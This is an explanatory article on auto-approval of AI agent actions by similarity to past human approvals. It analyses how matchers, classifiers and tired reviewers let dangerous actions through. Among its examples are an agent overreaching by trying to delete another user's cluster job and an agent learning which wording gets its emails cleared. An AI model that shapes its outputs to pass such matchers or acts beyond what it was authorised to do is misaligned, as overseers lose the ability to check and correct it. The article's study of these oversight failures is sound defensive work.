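# Auto-approval of AI outputs by similarity to past approvals

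## How past approvals are reused to clear new AI outputs

Auto-approval by similarity is a method of supervising AI systems. When a reviewer approves an output, software stores the decision and lets later outputs through without asking again if they are similar enough. Developers have built the method into coding assistants and into proxy programs that sit between AI systems and the services they use. Researchers have proposed versions of it for controlling access to personal data. Both groups are responding to the fact that people cannot review everything these systems produce.

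Most of the outputs at issue are actions of AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses that term for systems that combine a large language model with other software to run external tools. A tool is a single operation that a service offers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reading an email, transferring funds and deleting a file as examples. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values that specify the details. When an agent sends an email, the arguments are the recipient, subject, text and any attachment.

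An agent runs some calls immediately, but for others it stops and shows an approval prompt asking a person to allow or refuse the call. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe software practitioners getting these prompts when an agent tries to run a command, modify a file or reach an outside resource. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts controls into categories, and runtime approval is the only one in which the agent pauses for a human decision.

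In an experiment by Yan, people who had to approve each agent action separately answered 18 prompts in one simulated day. In flux7's *Supervisor Protocol*, part of the documentation for a proxy of this kind, the developer complains that several agents running at once generate requests faster than a person can review them, and that overnight runs stall while the person sleeps. The developer also states that 80 percent of approvals are routine, but gives no measurement to support the figure.

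Each time a person answers a prompt, the software records what the agent proposed and what the person decided. This record can then serve as a precedent, which the software reuses to decide on a new output or action. A procedure called the matcher decides whether a new output is similar enough to a precedent to be cleared. The matcher may compare much less information than the person saw when making the earlier decision.

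For example, a sales manager might approve three emails from an email agent, each sending the company's public brochure to a customer. The agent then proposes a fourth email with the same wording to another customer, but attaches the company's internal prices. A manager who opened the attachment would reject the email. The attachment is a relevant difference, meaning a difference between two cases that would change a careful reviewer's decision. If the matcher clears the email anyway, it makes a false clearance, which is when a match clears an output that a careful reviewer would have rejected.

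### Five ways to reuse an approval

**Exact matching**, the strictest method, clears a call only if it is identical to one already approved. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a planning page for the company's coding assistant, describes a first version that treats tools differently by danger. For searching and reading files, one approval covers every later use. For running commands and for writing, editing or deleting files, the software stores a hash of the approved call and clears only calls with the same hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the call changes. Someone who approved `npm install`, which installs a project's software dependencies, would not be prompted for that command again during the session.

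Even an exact match can miss a relevant change, because the hash covers only the call, not the circumstances in which it runs. `npm install` fetches whatever packages the project lists at that moment, and the list can change between runs. Similarly, an email call that identifies its attachment by file name would still match if the file's contents had changed. The more common complaint is that exact matching is too strict. In the brochure case, the new recipient alone would trigger a prompt, as it would have for the harmless second and third emails. GitLab later added wildcard approvals, which let a user approve, for instance, all `npm` calls for a session.

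**Pattern and prefix rules.** A wildcard approval covers every call of a certain form. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can create one by choosing "Yes, don't ask again" at a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, this choice is permanent for a shell command in a given project directory but lasts only until the end of the session for a file edit. A rule can name one exact command or contain an asterisk that stands for any sequence of characters. The rule `git * main` covers `git merge main`, which combines versions of the code on the user's own machine, and `git push origin main`, which sends changes to a shared server.

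Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may propose a prefix rule, which covers every command with a given beginning. The user has seen only one of those commands, and OpenAI tells users to review the prefix carefully before accepting it. Yan describes the same problem in Janus, a research system with an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case could fail to fit a later one.

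Another approach counts past decisions and ignores the form of the call. An example is mem7, the decision store that works with agent-mesh, a small open-source proxy through which agents' tool calls pass. The operator marks certain tools as needing human approval. When an agent calls one of them, the proxy searches the store for past decisions about that tool and that agent, according to flux7's *Auto-approve from mem7*. If it finds three or more approvals and no rejections, it clears the call and saves the clearance as a further decision. Otherwise, or if it can't reach the store, it sends the call for review. The check is on by default once the operator connects a store, but operators can change the threshold or switch the check off. Glama's *flux7-mesh*, a directory listing for the project under its later name, still includes approval from past decisions among the features.

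The lookup does not use the call's arguments. In flux7's demonstration, three stored approvals for the file-writing tool clear a fourth write, even though the search does not include the new file's location or content. With an email tool, three approved brochure emails would clear a fourth email with any text, recipient or attachment, unless one of the operator's fixed rules blocked it first.

The order of the checks makes this worse. flux7 recommends that a supervisor program, which handles routine requests on a person's behalf, pass high-stakes calls, including sending email, to a human. But in flux7's *Approval Flow*, the mem7 lookup comes before the queue that the supervisor program and the human work from, so after three approvals the fourth email reaches neither of them.

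Three approvals are weak evidence. If a careful reviewer would reject one in five of an agent's calls to some tool, and the calls are independent, the reviewer would still approve three in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Software can predict the user's decision instead of applying a fixed threshold. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected decisions from 205 people about which personal data an assistant could share. For each decision, a person's history records the request, the type of data, the tool requesting it and whether the person allowed it. A language model reads this history, along with details such as the person's age group and attitude to privacy, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score. A separate model suggests decisions based on what people with similar histories chose, and the language model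 receives these suggestions only when they are reliable enough. The combined system matched 85.1 percent of the decisions held back for testing.

Past answers are more informative for some subjects than others. Around 85 percent of participants either allowed everything or refused everything when the request concerned entertainment or the smart home, but only 32 to 44 percent did so for shopping, finance and travel. Some people whose answers varied would share their savings goals but not their bank account numbers, so a record containing only "finance" and "allowed" would not reliably predict their answers. Predicting approval is also different from judging safety. Even if the model correctly predicted that the manager would click "allow" on the fourth email, perhaps out of habit, the result would still be a false clearance.

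**Retrieving similar cases.** The last approach finds past cases that resemble the new one and has a model or a person weigh the differences. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) stores each assessed action as an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It also stores the action's overall risk score and the partial scores for the circumstances that contributed to it. For a new action, AURA searches for stored actions above a similarity threshold and considers several of the closest. If one matches exactly, AURA can reuse its score. If the match is close but not exact, AURA identifies the circumstances that differ and has a language model or a person score those again. If no stored action is similar, the new one gets a full assessment. In a sample setting, actions that score below 30 out of 100 go ahead without human review, and actions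 that score above 60 go to a person.

A precedent in AURA is looser than a recorded approval, since a model may have assigned the stored score with no human involved. But AURA has a step for handling differences, which mem7's count lacks. That step could catch the fourth email, but only if the description of the action covers the attachment's contents as well as the wording and the recipient.

These methods differ most in how many later outputs one approval can clear. A precedent's accepted set is the outputs that a matcher clears because of it, and its valid set is the outputs that it justifies clearing. A false clearance is an output in the accepted set but not in the valid set. An exact-match rule for the brochure emails has a tiny accepted set, so most of the valid set still needs new approval prompts. Under mem7's rule, the accepted set is everything the agent might send with the same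 tool.

### The argument for reuse

Whichever matcher a developer picks, clearing a new output because of an old approval depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The earlier approval was a sound judgment.
2. The new output matches the approved one on the features compared.
3. Outputs that match on those features rarely have a relevant difference.
4. No process produced or chose the new output because it matches.

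So the new output is probably acceptable.

The matcher establishes only premise 2. The other premises are assumptions about the reviewer, the world and the output's origin, which the software usually cannot check. A manager who approved three emails without opening the attachments leaves the same record as one who read every page. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they can also result from fatigue.

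Premise 3 has to cover whatever the matcher leaves out, so a coarser comparison requires a stronger premise. For an exact-match rule, the premise is that circumstances seldom change in a way that matters between two runs of the same command. For mem7's rule, it is that an agent's calls to one tool hardly ever differ in a way that matters, which is easy to accept for a tool that looks up the time but hard for one that sends email. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied based their decisions partly on an action's scope and risk and on whether it fitted the task, and a lookup by tool and agent includes almost none of that information. Michael and Roesner found a related assumption in two of the 21 permission systems they surveyed. Both systems update their policies from a user's choices but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update, as if one decision held for all future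 circumstances.

Premise 4 is needed because premise 3 is a frequency, which holds only for outputs like those it was measured on. Suppose a hypothetical agent writes 1,000 emails, and 900 of them carry the public brochure and use the standard wording. The other 100 carry internal prices, and only one of them uses the standard wording. A matcher that compares wording clears 901 emails, of which one, or about 0.1 percent, is a false clearance. The match is good evidence here because emails with prices nearly always use different wording.

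Now suppose the agent has learned that emails with the standard wording go through, and uses it for everything. The matcher clears all 1,000 emails and 100 of them are false clearances, which is 10 percent. The matcher, the precedents and the share of emails with prices are all as before, yet the rate of false clearances is ninety times as high. Writing D for a relevant difference and M for a match, Bayes' theorem gives

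P(D | M) = P(M | D) × P(D) / P(M).

P(D) stays at 0.1 throughout, but P(M | D), the chance that an email with prices matches, rises from 0.01 to 1. Anyone who measured the 0.1 percent before this change and relied on it afterwards would be applying a correct figure to a different population of emails.

Selection is any process, deliberate or not, that makes outputs more likely to appear because they pass the matcher. The agent in the example may just be repeating what worked, with no intention to deceive.

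The fourth brochure email could also go wrong without any selection. If the agent attached the wrong file by accident, all four premises may still be true, because "rarely" allows for exceptions. The conclusion is only that a matching output is *probably* acceptable, which doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. A company might accept one misspelled name in 901 emails but not the same risk of an error in its price list.

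## What a recorded approval shows about its case

The argument for reuse first assumes that the earlier approval was a sound judgment. The software only has a record that someone saw a prompt and clicked "allow". How much this reveals about the approved output depends on how often the same person would have allowed an output that deserved rejection. An experiment from August 2026 measured this for coding agents.

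### How often people approve a dangerous command

Anthropic ran the experiment before changing Claude Code's default from approval prompts to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a language model that judges each proposed action) does most of the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid professional testers working in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

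Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining 110 got past both. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that a classifier with this record still lets through 11 percent of the harmful actions.

Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every prompt draws on, so prompts about routine actions leave less for dangerous ones. Turan's results come from modeling rather than observing people, but the decline that Anthropic measured is what the model predicts.

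Software practitioners describe something similar. Among the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approve by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. This is a problem for any system that reuses approvals, because repetitive requests accumulate matching precedents fastest and are probably the ones people read least.

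### What one approval is worth

Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, shows how far an approval should change an estimate of danger:

odds of danger after approval = odds before × P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | safe).

The testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. If people approve nearly every safe command, a single approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 14 percent, and three independent approvals lower them by about 35 percent (0.864³ ≈ 0.65). If one command in 100 is dangerous, the chance of danger is still 0.87 percent after one approval and 0.65 percent after three.

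The table gives the same calculation for different stages of a session and, for comparison, for a hypothetical reviewer who catches nine in ten dangerous commands.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Odds multiplier, one approval | Odds multiplier, three approvals | Approvals needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 13 |
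| All testers | 13.6% | 0.86 | 0.65 | 16 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 45 |
| Hypothetical careful reviewer | 90% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1 |

These figures overstate the evidence from approvals for two reasons. First, people refuse some safe commands. If they approve only 97 percent of them, the multiplier for one approval by an average tester rises from 0.86 to 0.89, which makes the approval weaker evidence. Second, three approvals in a real record are rarely independent, because often the same person gives all three, sees the same fields in the prompt each time and overlooks the same things.

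This makes mem7's three-approval rule look even weaker. If one in five of an agent's calls should be rejected, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will still approve three in a row about half the time. A reviewer who approves all the good calls but catches only 13.6 percent of the bad ones will approve three in a row 92 percent of the time.

### Whether the testers were typical

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at risk. People whose own files are at risk may check more carefully, and 76.6 percent of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they do so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product.

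Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and people who opted into auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison suggests that careless approval isn't confined to paid testers, but it can't show how much an approval from someone doing their own work changes the odds of danger. If people doing their own work blocked half of all dangerous commands, one approval would halve those odds and three independent approvals would cut them to an eighth. Such approvals would be useful evidence, though still far weaker than the hypothetical careful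 reviewer's.

A simple count of approvals gives the same weight to a reviewer's first approval of the morning and their sixtieth of the afternoon, so a store could also record signs of how much attention went into each decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

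### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it gave in an earlier article. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report almost the same rate for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Over one week, Kiro's command-line version asked for permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls, and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests.

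The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people click without looking, although Anthropic partly reads these numbers that way. If nearly all requests are harmless, approving nearly all of them is correct. If users refused only dangerous requests, and caught 13.6 percent of them as the testers did, a refusal rate of 3 percent would mean that about 22 percent of requests were dangerous (0.03 / 0.136). If no requests were dangerous, the 3 percent could consist of mistakes and changes of mind.

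Kiro's data suggest that the harmless end of this range is more likely. When a language model took over the reviewing in an internal trial, it blocked under 1 percent of the actions it examined and referred about 2 percent to the user. The model examined only actions that no existing rule covered, and its judgments may be wrong, but a rate of one dangerous request in five looks very unlikely.

So the objection is right about most approvals, but it does little to support reusing them. Most approved commands are safe because most commands are safe, and a developer's approval makes that only slightly more likely. A past approval therefore adds little to what the developer could already assume. It adds least for types of action that are dangerous more often than average, where the developer most needs help.

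Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They can judge a plan against what they wanted done. A high rejection rate doesn't by itself make the remaining approvals reliable, since someone could reject plans for their style and still miss the dangerous ones. Reliability depends on how much more often people reject bad plans than good ones, and Anthropic doesn't break the figure down that way.

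### The act, the type or the purpose

Even a careful approval can be hard to reuse, because the store holds the same word, "approved", however far the person meant the approval to extend. For example, a sales manager who approved an email sending the public brochure to a customer may have approved only that message to that customer, a type of act (sending the brochure to customers), or a purpose (keeping customers informed about the company's products). On the first reading, the valid set is a single email. On the second, it includes the same email to other customers, and on the third, it may include a differently worded message with next year's brochure.

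Sometimes the person approving an action doesn't know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents working with files, and attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A person who approves that command has judged only its name, so auto-approving a later command because the name matches can run code that nobody has judged.

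An approval can also state a purpose without specifying the act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had approved canceling their own job, but the one the agent picked might have been someone else's.

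The auto mode classifier makes similar mistakes about consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user authorized, and it let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Sometimes it relied on a vague instruction, and sometimes on a single earlier approval of a similar action, even though it could read the user's messages and the agent's earlier calls.

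Purpose also affects whether people share personal data. *PrivacySIM* (2026), summarizing the study by Wu and colleagues, notes that the same person will share a type of data, such as location, with one app but not with another, depending on the purpose.

### When people decline to set a precedent

Yan's experiment directly tested how broadly people want their decisions to apply. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow",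 "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Yan assigned the actions to these types in advance, so errors by labeling software couldn't affect the outcome.

A standing rule states explicitly what a matcher infers from past approvals. When people could write such rules, most declined to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

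Their earlier answers help to explain why. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples of each type of action. For spending, one was a small fee needed to finish a task the user had requested, and the other was an optional extra nobody had requested. In 66 of the 140 pairs judged by the rule-writing group, the person gave the two examples different answers. Yan had designed most of the pairs to contrast, so the share would be lower for examples picked at random. But a matcher that compared only the type of action would have treated the two examples in each pair as the same case.

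Writing rules did not make participants stricter when they were prompted later. When an "ask" rule triggered a prompt about an overreaching action, they approved the action 67 percent of the time (133 of 199). The group that decided every action approved 40 percent of such prompts (96 of 238), and the group with model review approved 46 percent (142 of 308). Overall, the rule-writing group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action. It also blocked about 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

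Not all of the 133 approvals were mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a user may still welcome it. All 31 participants who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call. Approvals to read private messages are harder to explain this way. Of the people who got that prompt, 17 of 23 in the rule-writing group approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided everything. The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" got no prompt. The study also covered only one short scripted session with no real consequences.

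People's answers were also inconsistent. Under an "ask" rule, participants were prompted about 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. The details of the case may have changed their minds, or they may have clicked out of habit; Yan's data don't show which. A store of runtime decisions would contain the 24 approvals but none of the earlier refusals.

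This is a problem for reuse even if every one of those approvals was sensible. Someone who chooses "ask" wants to decide the next case separately. Software that uses the approval to clear the next case overrides the only instruction the person gave about how far the approval should extend.

### How matching multiplies a wrong decision

A mistaken approval affects only one case when a person reviews each case separately, but reusing the approval spreads the mistake to every later match. Suppose an agent proposes the same dangerous command 1,000 times, and its reviewers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers but make their decisions independently. If they reviewed every request, they would block about 136. If the first approval cleared all later requests, they would block an average of 0.16 requests before that approval and none after it.

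In content moderation, software has already acted on a reviewer's mistake. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes one such case, decided by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, about what users may post. Meta's software removed a cartoon of police officers beating a person sixteen months after a user posted it on Facebook, because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks store hashes of images that human reviewers have already judged, along with an action for the software to take on any match. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank meant for criminal organizations, even though two reviewers must agree before an image enters that bank.

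The software then removed the cartoon wherever it found a match. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals. The total number of removals is not public because Meta barred the Oversight Board from disclosing it. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022), a later case, reports that after Meta wrongly removed a music clip and added it to a bank, its software removed matching posts another 112 times.

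The cartoon was a precedent for removal, whereas auto-approval relies on precedents for letting things through. People whose posts disappear notice, and they can appeal. Appeals over the cartoon succeeded 98 percent of the time and set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a banked item after a small number of successful appeals, which the company expects more teams to adopt. An email wrongly cleared to go to a customer with internal prices in it produces no appeals to count, because the sender doesn't know there was anything to check and the customer has no reason to complain.

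Meta also reuses past approvals. It has "ignore" banks for acceptable images, and another system closes user reports about a post once human reviewers have cleared it a certain number of times. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision concerned a video that portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats and celebrated driving them out of a Croatian city. Users reported the video 397 times. Human reviewers decided about 40 times that it broke no rules, and Meta eventually concluded that all of those decisions were wrong.

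The reviewers behind those 40 clearances seem to have shared one reading of the rule, that only an explicit comparison of Serbs to rats would violate it, so the later clearances added almost no evidence to the first. If the clearances had been independent, and each as informative as a single approval by Anthropic's testers, together they would have multiplied the odds of a violation by about 0.003. The user whose appeal reached the Board could explain that the piper in the video stood for the Croatian army, which had expelled Serbs in 1995, but Meta's software had already rejected that user's report because of the earlier clearances.

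## Similarity, and near-duplicates that differ in substance

Even if the sales manager read all three brochure emails carefully before approving them, clearing a fourth because of those approvals still assumes that it matches them on the features compared (premise 2) and that matching emails rarely differ in a relevant way (premise 3). Whether both premises hold depends on which features someone chose to compare. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about this choice decades before anyone built a matcher for AI outputs.

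### Similar in what respects

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970, reprinted 1972), he argued that people who call two things similar have said almost nothing until they specify in what respects. In one of his examples, a spectator at an airport may notice the shape and color of the luggage, while a pilot cares about its weight and a passenger about its owner and destination. The spectator would therefore consider two identical black suitcases similar, but a passenger whose clothes are in one of them would not.

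Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem, because any two things share endlessly many. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a precise version of this, the ugly duckling theorem. He treated a property as the set of objects that have it, and showed that if all possible properties count equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

An office agent might write these three texts: the approved brochure email (B), the email with internal prices (P) and the canteen's lunch menu (M). These three texts form 2³ = 8 possible sets, and each set has an ordinary description. In the table, two texts agree on a property if both have it or both lack it.

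| Property | Texts that have it | B and P agree | B and M agree | P and M agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in Latin | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Attaches the brochure | B | no | no | yes |
| Contains internal prices | P | no | yes | no |
| Lists today's soup | M | yes | no | no |
| Uses the standard sales wording | B, P | yes | no | no |
| Contains nothing confidential | B, M | no | yes | no |
| Doesn't attach the brochure | P, M | no | no | yes |
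| Is in English | B, P, M | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair agrees on exactly four of the eight properties. However many objects there are, any two of them agree on half of the possible sets. One pair becomes more similar than another only when someone drops some of the rows or gives them unequal weight. The price email matches the approved email if only the wording counts, but if only confidentiality counts, the approved email matches the lunch menu and the price email matches neither.

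Later philosophers and psychologists answered Goodman, roughly, by pointing out that nobody compares things on every possible property. Once the context fixes which features count and how much, similarity has an exact definition, and such definitions predict people's judgments fairly well. But the developer of a matcher has to choose the features before seeing the cases, while a reviewer can notice something new each time. All four emails match on the two features that mem7 compares, but that match doesn't justify sending the one with the price list.

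### What the formulas weigh

The best-known formula for similarity between sets of features comes from Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*. If object a has the features A and object b has the features B, their similarity is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A).

The first term is the weight of the features that a and b share. The other two subtract the weight of the features that only a has and of those that only b has. The function f assigns the weights, and the nonnegative constants θ, α and β set how much each term matters.

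Suppose a matcher records four features of the approved email: standard wording, a customer as recipient, one attachment, and public content in the attachment. Each feature has a weight of 1, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½. The price email differs only in the attachment's content, so it scores 3 − ½ − ½ = 2. A harmless email that offers the same brochure in new words differs only in wording, so it also scores 2. If the developer gives public or internal content a weight of 10, the price email drops to −7 and the reworded one rises to 11. The formula now separates them, but only because the developer already knew that the attachment's content mattered most.

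The constants α and β can differ, which makes similarity depend on the direction of the comparison. In Tversky's experiments, people typically judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, an asymmetry that no ordinary distance measure can reproduce. If a is an approved email and b is a new one, β controls how much the matcher penalizes what the new email adds. An added attachment usually deserves more suspicion than a missing one, although leaving out a legal disclaimer can matter too. Case-based reasoning also uses factors, which are recorded features that count for or against a decision.

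Matchers that compare text usually use embeddings, as AURA does, and measure their cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings leaves a measure that depends only on their directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Swapping the two embeddings doesn't change the result, so adding a sentence to an approved email lowers the similarity exactly as much as removing that sentence from an approved longer version would.

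Cosine similarity also gives some changes in the text more weight than others, but these weights come from training the embedding model, and no developer chose them individually. An embedding may consist of thousands of numbers, and usually no single number represents the recipient or the attachment. Anything outside the text, such as the contents of a file that an email mentions only by name, has a weight of zero.

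*SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software that builds charts for advertisers. The near-duplicate requests "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but DDA and GA4 refer to different methods of crediting sales to advertisements, which define revenue incompatibly. Someone who received the chart for one request in answer to the other would get wrong figures with no sign of an error. The software therefore also compares the wording of the requests to detect differences in the names of the measures. Chillara and colleagues didn't test that comparison on its own, so the paper doesn't show how often it works.

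### Surface and structure

Two requests can also contain exactly the same words but mean different things. "Send Maria's salary review to Tom" and "Send Tom's salary review to Maria" differ only in whose review is sent and who receives it. If Maria is Tom's manager, a careful reviewer might approve the second request and refuse the first.

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of analogy that explains such cases. It distinguishes surface similarity, where the objects and their attributes are alike, from structural similarity, where the relations between the objects are alike. An atom looks nothing like the solar system, but textbooks picture both as small bodies revolving around a large one. Sending a salary review to an employee's manager and sending a test result to a patient's doctor share hardly any words, but in both cases the recipient needs the document to do their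 job. A reviewer deciding whether to allow a message is usually judging this kind of relation.

People don't reliably find structural matches either. In experiments that Gentner and two colleagues published in 1993, people who read a story were reminded mostly of earlier stories with similar characters and settings. But when asked which pairs of stories supported sound inferences, they preferred those with matching relations. A reviewer who picks a precedent because it comes to mind may therefore pick a poor one.

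Yan directly tested whether text similarity is a good guide to what a tool does. Three people used each tool's name, description and input format to label 120 tools by the actions each tool made possible, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. Yan then compared the labels they agreed on with those from four automatic methods, one of which copied the labels of the other tool with the most similar text.

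| Method | Main label correct | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the labels of the most similar tool | 45.8% | 43.3% |
| Sort tools into read, write or admin access | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Look for action words such as "delete" | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| Have a language model read the description | 90.0% | 72.5% |

Copying labels from the most similar tool got the main label wrong more than half the time. Searching for action words did far better, although it ignores most of the text. This is probably because a tool that reads calendar events and one that deletes them have nearly the same description apart from the verb. When copying got the main label right, it almost always got the full set of labels right too (52 of 55 tools). The most similar tool seems to have done either the same thing or something else entirely.

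Copying was at a disadvantage in this test because Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. Each tool also had only 119 others to copy from, so the most similar one may not have been very similar. The method copied even when the match was poor, whereas a matcher with a threshold would have sent those cases to a person. The 54 percent error rate is therefore not an estimate of false clearances, but it does show that text similarity can be a poor guide to whether two tools do the same thing, even when the text describes what they do. The language model had a small advantage because Yan had refined its instructions on 20 of the 120 tools, but it also got 90.0 percent of main labels right on the other 100.

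### Accepted and valid sets

The largest body of evidence about false matches comes from semantic caches, which store questions people have asked a language model along with its answers. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer, so the model doesn't have to run again. Auto-approval does its matching in the same way, but reuses a past decision rather than an answer.

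Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, give formulas for the valid set and the accepted set. Let k be a stored question, q a new one, E(k) and E(q) their embeddings, and τ the similarity threshold. ValidHit(k, q) equals 1 if the answer stored for k fully satisfies q, including every fact, constraint and instruction in it. The valid set and the accepted set of k are then

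V_k = {q : ValidHit(k, q) = 1}

A_k = {q : cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ}.

In an ideal cache, V_k and A_k are the same set. In a real one, some questions are in V_k but not in A_k, and the model answers them again needlessly. Others are in A_k but not in V_k, and the people who asked them get a wrong or incomplete answer. For approvals, k is the approved output and q is the new one, so the first error becomes a needless approval prompt and the second becomes a false clearance. Even a perfect match is invalid if the stored answer is wrong. If two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the stored answer is the Matterhorn, the second person gets the same wrong answer as the first.

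It might seem that a developer could make the sets coincide by finding the right threshold. This works only if every valid question scores higher than every invalid one. Suppose instead that q⁺ is valid, q⁻ is invalid, and

cos(E(k), E(q⁻)) ≥ cos(E(k), E(q⁺)).

Any threshold low enough to admit q⁺ then also admits q⁻. Suppose the reworded brochure email scores 0.90 against the approved one, and the email with the price list, which differs only in a file name, scores 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 clears the price list email and stops the brochure email. A threshold of 0.99 stops both, and one of 0.85 clears both. Some caches with error guarantees set a different threshold for each stored item, but that can't separate these two emails, since both are compared with the same precedent.

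This ordering happens in practice. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the cache in a PayPal system that answers employees' questions about company data. Of their 200 test questions, 54 rephrased a stored question and 146 needed a different answer, for example because they asked about another year, or about a decline instead of growth. All 146 passed the embedding threshold and 7 of the 54 rephrasings fell below it, so the threshold alone would have returned 146 wrong answers and withheld 7 right ones.

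Rathore and colleagues wrote the questions to be confusable, so the result is weak evidence of how often such pairs turn up in ordinary use. In *InstCache*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the English questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, through a widely used open-source cache. They then had a language model judge whether each matched pair would have similar answers. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, the judge rejected 29.86 percent of the matches. One rejected match paired a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness with one about Hugh Everett's. Another paired "is water wet?" with a request for a syllogism proving that it is.

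Raising the threshold to 0.95 didn't help. The judge rejected 33.55 percent of the matches, a slightly larger share than at the lower threshold. The share of all questions that the cache matched fell from 22.00 to 17.68 percent. Good matches fell from about 15.4 to 11.7 percent of all questions, while bad ones fell only from 6.6 to 5.9 percent, so the stricter setting mostly removed good matches. Zou and colleagues used a small, older embedding model, and some of the judge's verdicts are debatable, such as its refusal to match "how to create blog post" with a question about getting help to create a blog site. But these problems affect both thresholds, so they don't easily explain why the stricter one did no better.

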